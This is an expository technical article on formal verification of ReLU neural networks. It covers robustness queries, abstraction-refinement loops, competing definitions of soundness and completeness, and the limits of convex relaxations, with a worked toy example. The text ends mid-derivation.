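# Soundness, Completeness and Termination in Neural Network Verification and Its Abstraction-Refinement Loops

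## Robustness queries, over-approximation and the refinement loop

Neural network verification is the task of proving mathematically that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this because the sets of interest contain far too many inputs to try one by one, and any untested input might fail. In the standard example, an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly should give the same label when every pixel becomes very slightly lighter or darker. Many networks fail at this, which is one reason Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) give in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* for wanting proofs before networks go into safety-critical systems.

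A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. It may prove the condition or find an input that breaks it, and some verifiers may also stop without an answer. Roughly, a verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false condition, and complete if it never stops without an answer when the condition is true.

### ReLU networks

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes the values from the layer before, multiplies each of them by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum. Most work on verification concentrates on one activation function, the rectified linear unit:

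ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. The output layer usually skips this step and returns its weighted sums.

Elboher and colleagues give a small example in which one input feeds two hidden neurons with weights 1 and −1, and these feed a single output with weights 1 and 2. For the input 3, the hidden sums are 3 and −3, the ReLUs turn them into 3 and 0, and the output is 1·3 + 2·0 = 3. For the input −3, the hidden values after the ReLUs are 0 and 3, and the output is 1·0 + 2·3 = 6.

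Once it is known which neurons pass on their sum and which output zero, the whole network is a linear function of its input. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) build on this fact in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. The input region divides into pieces with flat sides, and the network is linear on each piece. The linear problem on each piece is easy to solve, but the number of pieces makes verification difficult.

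### From a photograph to a query

"Very slightly lighter or darker" is usually defined by the L-infinity ball of radius ε around an input x₀, which contains every x whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. This ball is a box, because each coordinate can vary independently within its own interval. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of small colour photographs with ε = 1/255. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with 256 levels, this lets each of the 3,072 input numbers move up or down by one level.

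A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin against a wrong class p is the score of the right class minus the score of p. If the right class scores 2.0 and the two others score 1.4 and 0.9, the margins are 0.6 and 1.1. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) defines a network as locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if and only if the smallest margin, over all wrong classes and all inputs in the ball, is above 0. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires only that no margin be negative, so an input on which the right class ties with a wrong one still passes.

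Robustness is one instance of a more general question. A verification query is a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. The query asks whether some input satisfies P while its output satisfies Q. Q describes the unwanted behaviour, so the answers run the opposite way from what one might expect:

- UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, and the property holds.
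- SAT (satisfiable) means that one does exist, and it is a counterexample to the property.

For robustness, P confines the input to the ball, and Q is true when some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Other queries don't involve small perturbations. A common set of benchmarks comes from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft is nearby. One of its properties requires the advice "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far away. For this property, P confines the input to cases where the other aircraft is far away, and Q is true when the network gives any other advice.

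The convention for Q is common but not universal. Kaulen and colleagues follow it. In their account, competition specifications describe counterexamples, so a tool proves a property by showing that its specification is unsatisfiable. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) instead uses Q for the desired behaviour.

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) gives a real example of a robustness query on small networks, each with a single layer of 10 neurons. The query lets each input value vary within an interval and requires the target class to outscore all the others. At that size, Marabou, a verifier that treats the query as a constraint-solving problem, always reaches a definite answer. The competition benchmarks range from networks with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million.

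### One output that never exceeds c

Queries about several outputs at once are awkward to reason about, so many algorithms assume that the network has a single output y and that Q has the form y > c. The property to prove is then that y never exceeds c. This assumption loses little generality, because a few extra neurons at the end of the network can compare the original outputs.

Suppose the unwanted behaviour is "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃". Elboher and colleagues add two neurons, t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and a new output z = t₁ + t₂. Neither t₁ nor t₂ can be negative, so z is above 0 exactly when at least one comparison is true. The property to verify is therefore z ≤ 0.

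The same trick works for robustness, with one extra neuron for each wrong class, but it discards information: z is 0 whether the right class wins narrowly or by a lot. An alternative is to output the largest of the differences "wrong score minus right score", which is the smallest margin with its sign flipped. In the example with scores 2.0, 1.4 and 0.9, that output is −0.6. Taking a maximum looks like a new kind of operation, but Bunel and colleagues show how to build it from ReLUs:

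max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l

Here l is any number known to be no greater than b. The last two terms then add up to b, and the first adds any amount by which a exceeds b. Repeating this in pairs gives the maximum of any number of scores. If ties are acceptable, robustness then means that the output never exceeds 0. Setting c slightly below 0 rules out ties. For example, c = −0.01 requires a margin of at least 0.01 everywhere in the ball.

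### A network small enough to check by hand

Let network A have one input x between −1 and 1 and compute

A(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The network A has two hidden neurons with incoming weights of 1, biases of 0 and −0.5, and outgoing weights of 1 and −1, respectively. The property is A(x) ≤ 0.6. In the query, P is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 (an L-infinity ball of radius 1 around 0) and Q is A(x) > 0.6.

The first ReLU switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = 0.5, which leaves three stretches to look at.

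| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | A(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | x | 0 | x, rising from 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | x | x − 0.5 | 0.5 |

For x from 0.5 to 1, the two neurons grow at the same rate, so their difference stays at x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. This is the true maximum of A. The property holds by a margin of 0.1, so the correct answer to the query is UNSAT.

The calculation went through every combination of neurons being on or off. Two neurons have four conceivable combinations, but only three occur here because the second neuron cannot be on while the first is off. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so it has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations (a 91-digit number). Most of these never occur, and good algorithms avoid checking most of the rest. However, the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and properties, and exact verifiers can take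 time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Over-approximation

One response to the cost is to verify something simpler. For a property of the form "the output never exceeds c", an over-approximation of N is a simplified network N̄ whose output is at least as large as the original's on every permitted input:

N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every x that satisfies P

Elboher and colleagues guarantee the inequality for all inputs, while Liu and colleagues require it only where P holds. The weaker requirement leaves more room to simplify, because behavior outside that region doesn't affect the query.

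The inequality makes one answer transferable and the other not:

- If N̄(x) ≤ c for every permitted x, then N(x) ≤ N̄(x) ≤ c, so the property holds for N too.
- If N̄(x₀) > c for some permitted x₀, then N(x₀) may still be on either side of c, because N(x₀) ≤ N̄(x₀) is all that is known.

If N(x₀) is at most c, x₀ is a spurious counterexample, because it violates the property in the simplified network but not in the original. Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with an input on which the original returns 3 and the over-approximation returns 5. If the aim is to show that the output never exceeds 10, this error may well be harmless. But if the limit is 4, the verifier can return this input as a counterexample even though the original network's output is within the limit.

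Network A illustrates this in full. Its second neuron only subtracts from the output, so deleting it can never lower the output. The result, Ā(x) = ReLU(x), is an over-approximation of A with half the hidden neurons. This is a minimal case of what Liu and colleagues call Freeze, which replaces a neuron with a constant bound on its value (here 0). The maximum of Ā is 1, so verifying Ā proves that A(x) ≤ 1 but not that A(x) ≤ 0.6. A verifier checking the 0.6 bound on Ā could return x = 1, where Ā(1) = 1, but a single evaluation of the original network gives A(1) = 0.5, which shows that the counterexample is spurious.

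Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, state the requirement for a simplified model more generally, as the condition that the query on the original must be UNSAT whenever the query on the simplified model is UNSAT. This covers networks that output a single number, and also models that return a range of possible outputs, as long as the range always contains the true one.

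### The refinement loop

A spurious counterexample leaves the original question open, but it does show an input on which the simplification is too crude. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, uses that information in a loop of four steps:

1. Build an over-approximation N̄ of the original network N, for instance by merging neurons.
2. Run a verifier, the back-end verifier, on the query ⟨N̄, P, Q⟩. If the answer is UNSAT, stop and report that the property holds for N.
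3. If the answer is SAT, run the counterexample through N itself. If it violates the property there too, stop and report it.
4. If it is spurious, refine N̄, which means making it more exact while keeping it an over-approximation. Then return to step 2.

The refinement loop comes from model checking, which automatically checks hardware and software designs against a specification over all their possible states. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) introduced the loop under that name. The paper's abstraction merges states. In its traffic-light example, merging green and yellow into one state, "go", creates a spurious run in which the light stays at "go" forever and never returns to red.

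On network A, the loop might start from Ā, receive x = 1 as a counterexample, find that it is spurious, and refine by putting the second neuron back. The simplified network is then A itself, and a back-end verifier that handles it exactly returns UNSAT in the second round. The loop saved no work in this case, since it verified the full network after one wasted attempt. If the property had been A(x) ≤ 1, the first round would have proved it with a single hidden neuron. The hope behind CEGAR is that large networks often resemble the second case, so that a proof succeeds while N̄ is still much smaller than the original network.

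In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) run the same four steps without removing or merging neurons. They replace each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with a pair of straight-line bounds, an over-approximation called a relaxation. When the bounds are too loose, they refine by picking one of these neurons and splitting the query into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.

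## What sound, complete and incomplete mean

A verifier can answer a query with "holds" (UNSAT), "violated" (SAT) or "unknown". Szász and colleagues define soundness and completeness in terms of these answers:

- A verifier is sound if the property is true whenever the verifier answers "holds".
- A verifier is complete if it answers "holds" whenever the property is true.

Both definitions concern one answer, "holds". A sound verifier gives it only when the property is true, and a complete verifier gives it whenever the property is true. The table compares each possible outcome with the truth and has an extra row for programs that never stop.

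| What the verifier does | The property is true | The property is false |
|---|---|---|
| answers "holds" | correct | soundness forbids this |
| answers "violated" | completeness forbids this | correct |
| answers "unknown" | completeness forbids this | allowed |
| never answers | completeness forbids this | allowed |

A verifier that is both sound and complete therefore answers "holds" on exactly the true properties. Both definitions still allow it to answer "unknown" or run forever on every false property. Many authors want to rule this out too, and much of the confusion over the word "complete" comes from the two cells marked "allowed".

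"Incomplete" usually means sound but not complete. An incomplete verifier answers "unknown" on some true properties, typically because its over-approximation is too loose. Because it never certifies a false property, the share of test images it certifies as robust is a lower bound on the share that really is. The share that survives an attack is an upper bound.

In an example with handwritten digits from *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026), the upper bound is 48%. A fast verifier based on linear programming certifies 14% of the images, and a slower one based on semidefinite programming certifies 22%. Running the fast one first, and the slow one only on the images left over, certifies 36% and takes 72 minutes instead of 156. The slow verifier does worse alone because it often fails to converge. The combination is sound because it returns "holds" only when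 one of two sound verifiers does.

### Programs that satisfy a definition trivially

A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, because it never answers "holds". A program that always answers "violated" is sound for the same reason, even though it is wrong about every true property. A program that always answers "holds" is complete.

The scoring rule of the 2025 competition handles these cases fairly well. Kaulen and colleagues write that a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 150. One benchmark, SAT ReLU, contains 50 true and 50 false properties by construction. Always answering "unknown" would score 0 on it, and always answering "holds" would score 50·10 − 50·150 = −7,000.

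An attack search is a more realistic case. It looks for a counterexample by trying inputs, often by following the network's gradient towards a lower margin. Suppose that it answers "holds" when it finds nothing. Szász and colleagues point out that this method is complete: if the property is true, there is no counterexample to find, so the search always ends with "holds". It is unsound because it can miss a counterexample that does exist. (They add that the search has to run the network as deployed, since rounding can change its outputs.)

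SobolBox, one of the competition's entrants, roughly works by sampling inputs from an evenly spread sequence, improving the most extreme ones by local optimisation, and checking the resulting output bounds against the property. Its developer labels its UNSAT answers "high-confidence but unsound". On SAT ReLU it earned points for 10 answers and penalties for 33, for a total of −4,850 points. Across the regular benchmarks, the organisers counted 55 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. That number rose to 437 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking whether a counterexample breaks the property. SobolBox can also answer "unknown", so it isn't strictly complete either.

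If an attack search answers "unknown" instead of "holds" when it finds no counterexample, it becomes sound and stops being complete, though it still finds the same counterexamples.

### Rival meanings of "complete"

The definition above, that a complete verifier proves every true property, also appears in the introduction to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a widely used survey by Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019). Another survey, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), uses hypothesis testing to explain that a complete verifier raises no false alarms. It calls a false alarm a false positive, while Maleki and colleagues call the same error a false negative because they treat "robust" as the positive result.

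Other authors use "complete" for a verifier that always decides. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a complete algorithm to produce a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. This requirement rules out both "allowed" cells in the table. The paper also defines soundness more broadly, to cover counterexamples as well as proofs, so the program that always answers "violated" is no longer sound. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier in the 2025 competition, likewise call it complete for ReLU networks because it gives a true or false result "given enough time".

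Another usage equates "complete" with "exact", which can mean two things. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call a method exact if it reports whether some permitted perturbation changes the class, which means it always decides. They contrast exact methods with "conservative" ones, which either certify an input or decline to. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, uses "complete" for verifiers that compute the worst-case margin exactly.

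Computing the margin exactly is a stronger requirement than deciding the query. Take network A from the previous section, with the property A(x) ≤ 0.6. A verifier that shows A(x) ≤ 0.55 has decided the query without finding the true maximum, 0.5. Taken literally, De Palma's definition would exclude a verifier that always stops at this point. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, state that verification doesn't need the exact optimum, though the optimum shows the user by how much a property holds.

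Bunel and colleagues also use "unsound" in an unusual way. They sort algorithms into three classes:

- Unsound algorithms can only prove that some of the false properties are false.
- Incomplete algorithms can only prove that some of the true properties are true.
- Complete algorithms can "report all correct properties".

So "unsound" here describes a tool that finds counterexamples but never proves anything. An attack search that answers "unknown" when it finds nothing is unsound in this terminology but sound by the definition of Szász and colleagues, who note the difference in terminology. The complete algorithms that Bunel and colleagues study settle both true and false properties, so they seem to use "complete" to mean that an algorithm always decides correctly.

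Soundness and completeness can also describe a logical encoding instead of a program. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) translates a property into a formula of linear arithmetic. Soundness means that if the formula is valid, the property is true. Completeness means that if the formula is not valid, any assignment that makes it false gives a real counterexample. For the network f(x) = x and the claim that f(x) ≥ 1 whenever x is within 0.1 of 1, x = 0.99 is a counterexample. Completeness depends on whether linear arithmetic can express every function in the network exactly.

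In most papers that call a verifier complete, the word means that it is sound, stops, and always gives the right answer.

### "Violated" answers, termination and time limits

The survey by Liu and colleagues separates these demands when it gets to its formal definitions:

- Soundness: if the solver returns "holds", the property is true.
- Completeness: the solver never returns "unknown", and if it returns "violated", the property is false.
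- Termination: the solver always finishes after a finite number of steps.

Termination has to be on the list because a program that loops forever on every query is sound and complete by these definitions: it never returns a wrong answer or "unknown". It is not complete by the definition of Szász and colleagues, because it fails to return "holds" for true properties.

Soundness in this sense also doesn't guarantee that "violated" answers are correct. All the methods in the survey are sound and terminate, but some can wrongly return "violated" because they compute a set that contains every possible output and give that answer whenever the set extends beyond the permitted outputs. For example, a verifier that analyzed only Ā, the over-approximation of network A without its second neuron, would wrongly report A(x) ≤ 0.6 as violated, and it could still be sound.

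This error is easy to catch if the verifier has to supply an input along with its answer, because running the original network once on that input is enough to check it, as in the third step of the CEGAR loop. If the check fails, the verifier can answer "unknown". Similarly, when tools disagree in the competition, the tool that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, and the organisers recompute the network's output instead of relying on the tool's figure. No single run of the network can confirm a "holds" answer, so soundness errors are much harder to notice.

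A verifier that is guaranteed to terminate may still take far too long, since the problem is NP-complete, so users set time limits. A complete verifier that reaches its limit stops without a verdict, which amounts to answering "unknown", and the competition gives both outcomes 0 points. The verifier is still sound, but it is no longer complete for that user.

How much this matters depends on the networks. On ACAS Xu, which has 186 queries and a limit of 116 seconds for each, PyRAT settled 185 and the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled all 186. On cifar100, which has 200 queries about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and a limit of 100 seconds for each, PyRAT settled 86 and α,β-CROWN settled 129. With more time, a complete verifier could in principle settle the remaining queries, while a verifier that computes one fixed relaxation would still return "unknown".

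### δ-completeness

Some methods give up part of completeness in a controlled way. One example is δ-completeness, which comes from work on formulas over the real numbers. No algorithm can decide all such formulas once they include the sine function. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, showed that an algorithm can solve an easier problem when every variable has a bounded range. Their procedure answers either "unsat", which means that the formula has no solution, or "δ-sat", which means that a slightly weakened version of it has one. For example, the weakened version of x = 0 is |x| ≤ δ. If both answers are true, the procedure may return either.

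*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) brought this idea to neural networks with a verifier called Charon. Charon first uses gradients to search for an input with a low margin. If that input's margin is 0 or less, Charon returns it as a counterexample. Otherwise it tries to prove robustness with an over-approximation. If the proof fails, it splits the input region in two and repeats the procedure on each part.

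This algorithm is sound but might never stop. If the region contains a counterexample, no proof can succeed on a part that contains it, and the gradient search can keep missing it however small the part becomes. A search that always found the lowest margin would solve this, but as Anderson and colleagues remark, such a search would itself be a complete verifier.

Their solution is to report any input whose margin is at most δ, for some small positive δ. The algorithm then always stops, provided that the initial region is bounded and two further assumptions hold:

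- Every split shrinks the region's diameter by at least a fixed factor.
- The over-approximation's set of outputs has a diameter of at most K times the region's diameter, for some constant K.

The reason is that, for a region of diameter D, every score in the output set is within K·D of the score at the input that the search returned, so every margin is within 2K·D of that input's margin. Once 2K·D is below δ, either that input has a margin of at most δ and Charon reports it, or every margin in the set is above 0 and the proof succeeds. With K = 10 and δ = 0.01, this happens at the latest when D is below 0.0005, which takes 11 halvings for a single input that varies over an interval of length 1.

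δ-completeness weakens the guarantee that a "violated" answer is correct, but a "holds" answer is as reliable as before. If the smallest margin in the region is above δ, Charon has to answer "holds". If it is above 0 but no more than δ, Charon may give either answer, and "violated" would be a false alarm. Even when the property is false, the input that Charon returns may have a small positive margin and so not be a real counterexample.

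In network A, the margin is the distance from the output to the limit of 0.6, and its smallest value is 0.1. With δ = 0.01, a δ-complete verifier must prove the property. With δ = 0.2, it could return x = 0.5 as a violation, although A(0.5) is 0.5, which is below the limit.

### Stopping at a gap of ε

Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, leave the same kind of borderline case undecided instead. Their verifier tries to locate the smallest margin f* between two bounds. A relaxation gives a lower bound. An upper bound comes from an optimisation problem that represents every ReLU exactly, so each solution corresponds to an actual input and its margin. The verifier splits the query into cases to bring the bounds together, and stops in one of three situations:

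- The lower bound is above 0, and the answer is "safe".
- The upper bound is below 0, and the answer is "unsafe", with a counterexample.
- The bounds are within ε of each other, and the answer is the remaining gap.

Here "holds" and "violated" keep their full meaning, and only the guarantee of reaching one of them is weaker. If the verifier stops only because the gap is small enough, 0 and f* both lie between bounds at most ε apart, so f* is within ε of 0. The user therefore learns more than from a plain "unknown". Li and colleagues still class their method as formally incomplete, which is correct under all the definitions above. The method also caps the number of iterations, so a run can end with a gap wider than ε.

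The general branch-and-bound algorithm that Bunel and colleagues describe already stops when its bounds are within ε of each other, because it is designed to find the minimum. For a yes-or-no query, they simplify it to discard every case whose lower bound is above 0, so it no longer needs the tolerance.

The overall lower bound must be the smallest lower bound among the remaining cases, which is how Bunel and colleagues compute it. The pseudocode for E-Globe takes the largest instead. This is presumably an error in the write-up, but a program that followed it literally would be unsound, because one safe case would be enough to declare the whole query safe.

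### Certificates that hold with high probability

Randomized smoothing weakens soundness itself, and it also changes what the certificate is about. Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and returns the class that f is most likely to assign to the noisy input. Suppose that f assigns the top class with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

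R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, so the certified region is a round ball and not a box. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and R is about 1.

If p were known, this certificate would be certain. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from random samples. It uses a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, and abstains if this bound is too low. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) restates the resulting guarantee that if the procedure returns a class and a radius, the certificate holds with probability 1 − α. This probability is over the random samples, not the inputs in the ball. An unlucky sample can produce a radius that is too large, and an attacker could then find a counterexample inside it.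 With α = 0.001, each run has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate.

The method is also incomplete, because it can abstain on inputs where g is robust. The certificate covers only g. The original network f may well change its answer inside the ball, so smoothing doesn't resolve a verification query about f. But it makes no assumptions about the structure of f and works with very large networks. In 2019, when exact methods had reached only about 100,000 activations, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5.

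*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* calls methods of this kind "probably sound", and they can appear alongside sound ones in the same results table. NNV, another entrant in the 2025 competition, includes a sampling-based method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On cifar100, NNV reported that 190 of the 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29. These add up to 219, so the two tools contradict each other on at least 19 queries. The organisers counted no wrong results for NNV when they checked counterexamples strictly, and 19 when they allowed the tolerance of one millionth. The probabilistic method is the most likely cause, since NNV settled only 110 of the 186 queries on the far smaller ACAS Xu networks.

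## Why a sound verifier can fail to prove a true property

The property A(x) ≤ 0.6 is true, and network A is small enough to check by hand, yet many incomplete verifiers would answer "unknown". They compute a range that must contain every output instead of finding the largest output, and here that range extends above 0.6.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose that a layer computes z = Wv + b and that each value in v lies between known bounds l and u. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, write the new bounds in a form that comes to this, with midpoints m = (l + u)/2 and half-widths r = (u − l)/2:

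Wm + b − |W|r ≤ z ≤ Wm + b + |W|r

|W| is the matrix of absolute values of W's entries. The ReLU never decreases, so if its input lies between l and u, its output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). Computing these bounds takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

In network A, x lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's sum does too, and its output h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's sum lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and its output h₂ between 0 and 0.5. Since A(x) = h₁ − h₂, the upper bound is 1 − 0 = 1 and the lower bound is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, while the true range is 0 to 0.5.

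No input produces an output of 1, because that would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 at once. h₁ is 1 only when x = 1, but h₂ is 0 only when x is at most 0.5. Intervals lose the information that both neurons depend on the same x.

### The triangle relaxation

The triangle relaxation keeps track of how each neuron's output depends on its input. If l ≥ 0, the neuron always passes its input on, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0, so neither case needs any approximation. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, and its graph bends at 0. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains this graph between l and u:

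h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l).

The triangle relaxation contains input-output pairs that no ReLU produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a relaxation can include such fake activations and still be sound, as long as it never excludes a true one.

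All the constraints are linear, so a linear program can find the largest output that they allow. In network A, the constraints that matter for the upper bound are h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x − 0.5. Together they give

A(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 0.5. The triangle therefore proves A(x) ≤ 0.8, which intervals cannot do, but leaves A(x) ≤ 0.6 undecided.

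### Linear bounds without a linear program

Solving linear programs is slow when a network has many neurons. CROWN and DeepPoly, which Baader and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, avoid it by keeping only one lower line for each unstable neuron, h ≥ λz, with a slope λ between 0 and 1. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, derive the bounds by repeated substitution. For an upper bound, the steps are:

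1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values.
2. Replace each value that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each value that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Write the sums that now appear in terms of the layer before, collect the weights, and repeat from step 2 until only the input x is left.
4. The output is now at most a·x + c for some vector a and number c. Over an L-infinity ball with centre x₀ and radius ε, the maximum of this expression is a·x₀ + c + ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

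The lines in step 2 depend on l and u, so the method must first run the same procedure for every hidden neuron. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers.

Network A has one hidden layer, so a single substitution is enough:

A(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λ(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − λ)x + 0.5 + 0.5λ

For x between −1 and 1, the maximum is |0.5 − λ| + 0.5 + 0.5λ. The result depends heavily on the slope:

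| Slope λ | Upper bound on A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 |

DeepPoly typically sets the lower line's slope λ to 0 or 1, depending on l and u. The second neuron's input runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so λ = 0 leaves the smaller area between the two lines, and the bound is 1, no better than with intervals. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, which here gives a slope of 0.25. Li, Song and Li, who build on α,β-CROWN, treat the slope as a parameter to optimise. The best slope here is 0.5, which matches the triangle's bound of 0.75. No slope can improve on that bound, because the triangle already includes all of these lower lines.

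### Where the gap comes from

Every point in a triangle is an average of points on the true graph of the ReLU. At x = 0.5, the triangle allows h₁ = 0.75, which can only come from averaging the graph's points at x = −1 and x = 1 with weights 1/4 and 3/4. With the same weights, the average of h₂'s values at these two inputs, 0 and 0.5, is 0.375, and the output is 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375.

The relaxation also allows h₂ = 0 at x = 0.5. No average of other inputs gives this pair of values, so it must come from the input 0.5 itself, where h₁ = 0.5 and the output is 0.5. The bound of 0.75 combines h₁ from the average with h₂ from the single input. The constraints allow this because each of them concerns only one neuron. If both neurons had to use the same average, the output would be an average of true outputs and could not exceed 0.5.

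A multi-neuron relaxation enforces this by bounding several neurons jointly. For network A, it can include the constraint h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0.5, which immediately proves the property.

Rewriting the network also works. Take

B(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

which follows a construction by Baader and colleagues. B computes exactly the same function as A. With intervals, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, the outer one between 0 and 0.5, and B between 0 and 0.5. The cheapest method now finds the exact range and proves B(x) ≤ 0.6. So whether an incomplete verifier succeeds depends on the weights that encode a function as well as on the function itself.

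### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019 it was unclear how much choosing better lines could help in practice. Salman and colleagues put the existing verifiers based on linear relaxations into one framework and proved that none of them can give tighter bounds than the best relaxation that treats each activation separately, which for ReLU networks is the triangle. The limit also applies to verifiers that solve the dual problem, a reformulation some use for speed.

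They then measured the best results the triangle relaxation can give. Their algorithm, LP-ALL, solves a linear program for the lower and upper bound of every hidden neuron, and then one for each margin. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared LP-ALL with a faster relaxation-based algorithm by Wong and Kolter, an attack search, and an exact solver with a one-hour time limit.

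The table gives some results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on the MNIST handwritten digits. The robust error is the share of test images for which the network misclassifies at least one permitted input.

| Training | ε | True robust error | Upper bound from LP-ALL | Upper bound from the faster algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
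| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On relaxation bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

Where the exact solver ran out of time, the true error is known only as a range. For the network trained on attacked images, the true error is at most 34.37%, yet LP-ALL leaves 61.59% of the images uncertified. At least 27% of the images are therefore robust but can't be certified by any verifier in the framework. The faster algorithm leaves only about 10 percentage points more of the images uncertified.

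Salman and colleagues also used an attack to search for the largest radius without a counterexample, on ten images from each of two datasets. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or on attacked images, the attack succeeded at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. This gap overstates the looseness of the relaxation if the attack missed closer counterexamples, and the sample is small, so the exact solver's results are stronger evidence.

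The barrier applies only to methods inside the framework. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a relaxation that overcomes it while still handling one neuron at a time. The triangle relaxation relates a neuron's output to the weighted sum of its inputs, while the newer one relates it to the individual inputs. A fast algorithm based on the newer relaxation beat the strongest algorithm that the barrier allows. The newer relaxation wouldn't help with network A, where each neuron has only one input.

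### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

Networks A and B raise a more general question: does every function have some network that a cheap relaxation can handle exactly? Baader and colleagues call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives the exact minimum and maximum on every input box. They consider continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute, and ask whether each one has a finite ReLU network for which a given relaxation is precise. For functions of one input on an interval, the answers are:

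| Relaxation | Every monotone function | Every convex function | Every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, with λ always 0 or always 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Joint bounds on a whole layer | yes | yes | yes |

The function that A and B compute never decreases, so by the first column, a network like B must exist. The absolute value |x| is convex but not monotone, and by an earlier theorem of Mirman and colleagues, no network that computes it has a precise interval analysis.

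The triangle relaxation is also precise for more networks than DeepPoly is. A network can build a convex function by adding one ReLU for each bend, with each ReLU opening to the left or to the right. DeepPoly with λ = 0 is precise for exactly one such network, up to minor details of its form. The triangle is precise whichever way each ReLU opens, so for a function with 10 bends it is precise for all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of directions.

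With two inputs, the triangle fails on very simple functions. The maximum of x and y is y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle's upper bound is

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2

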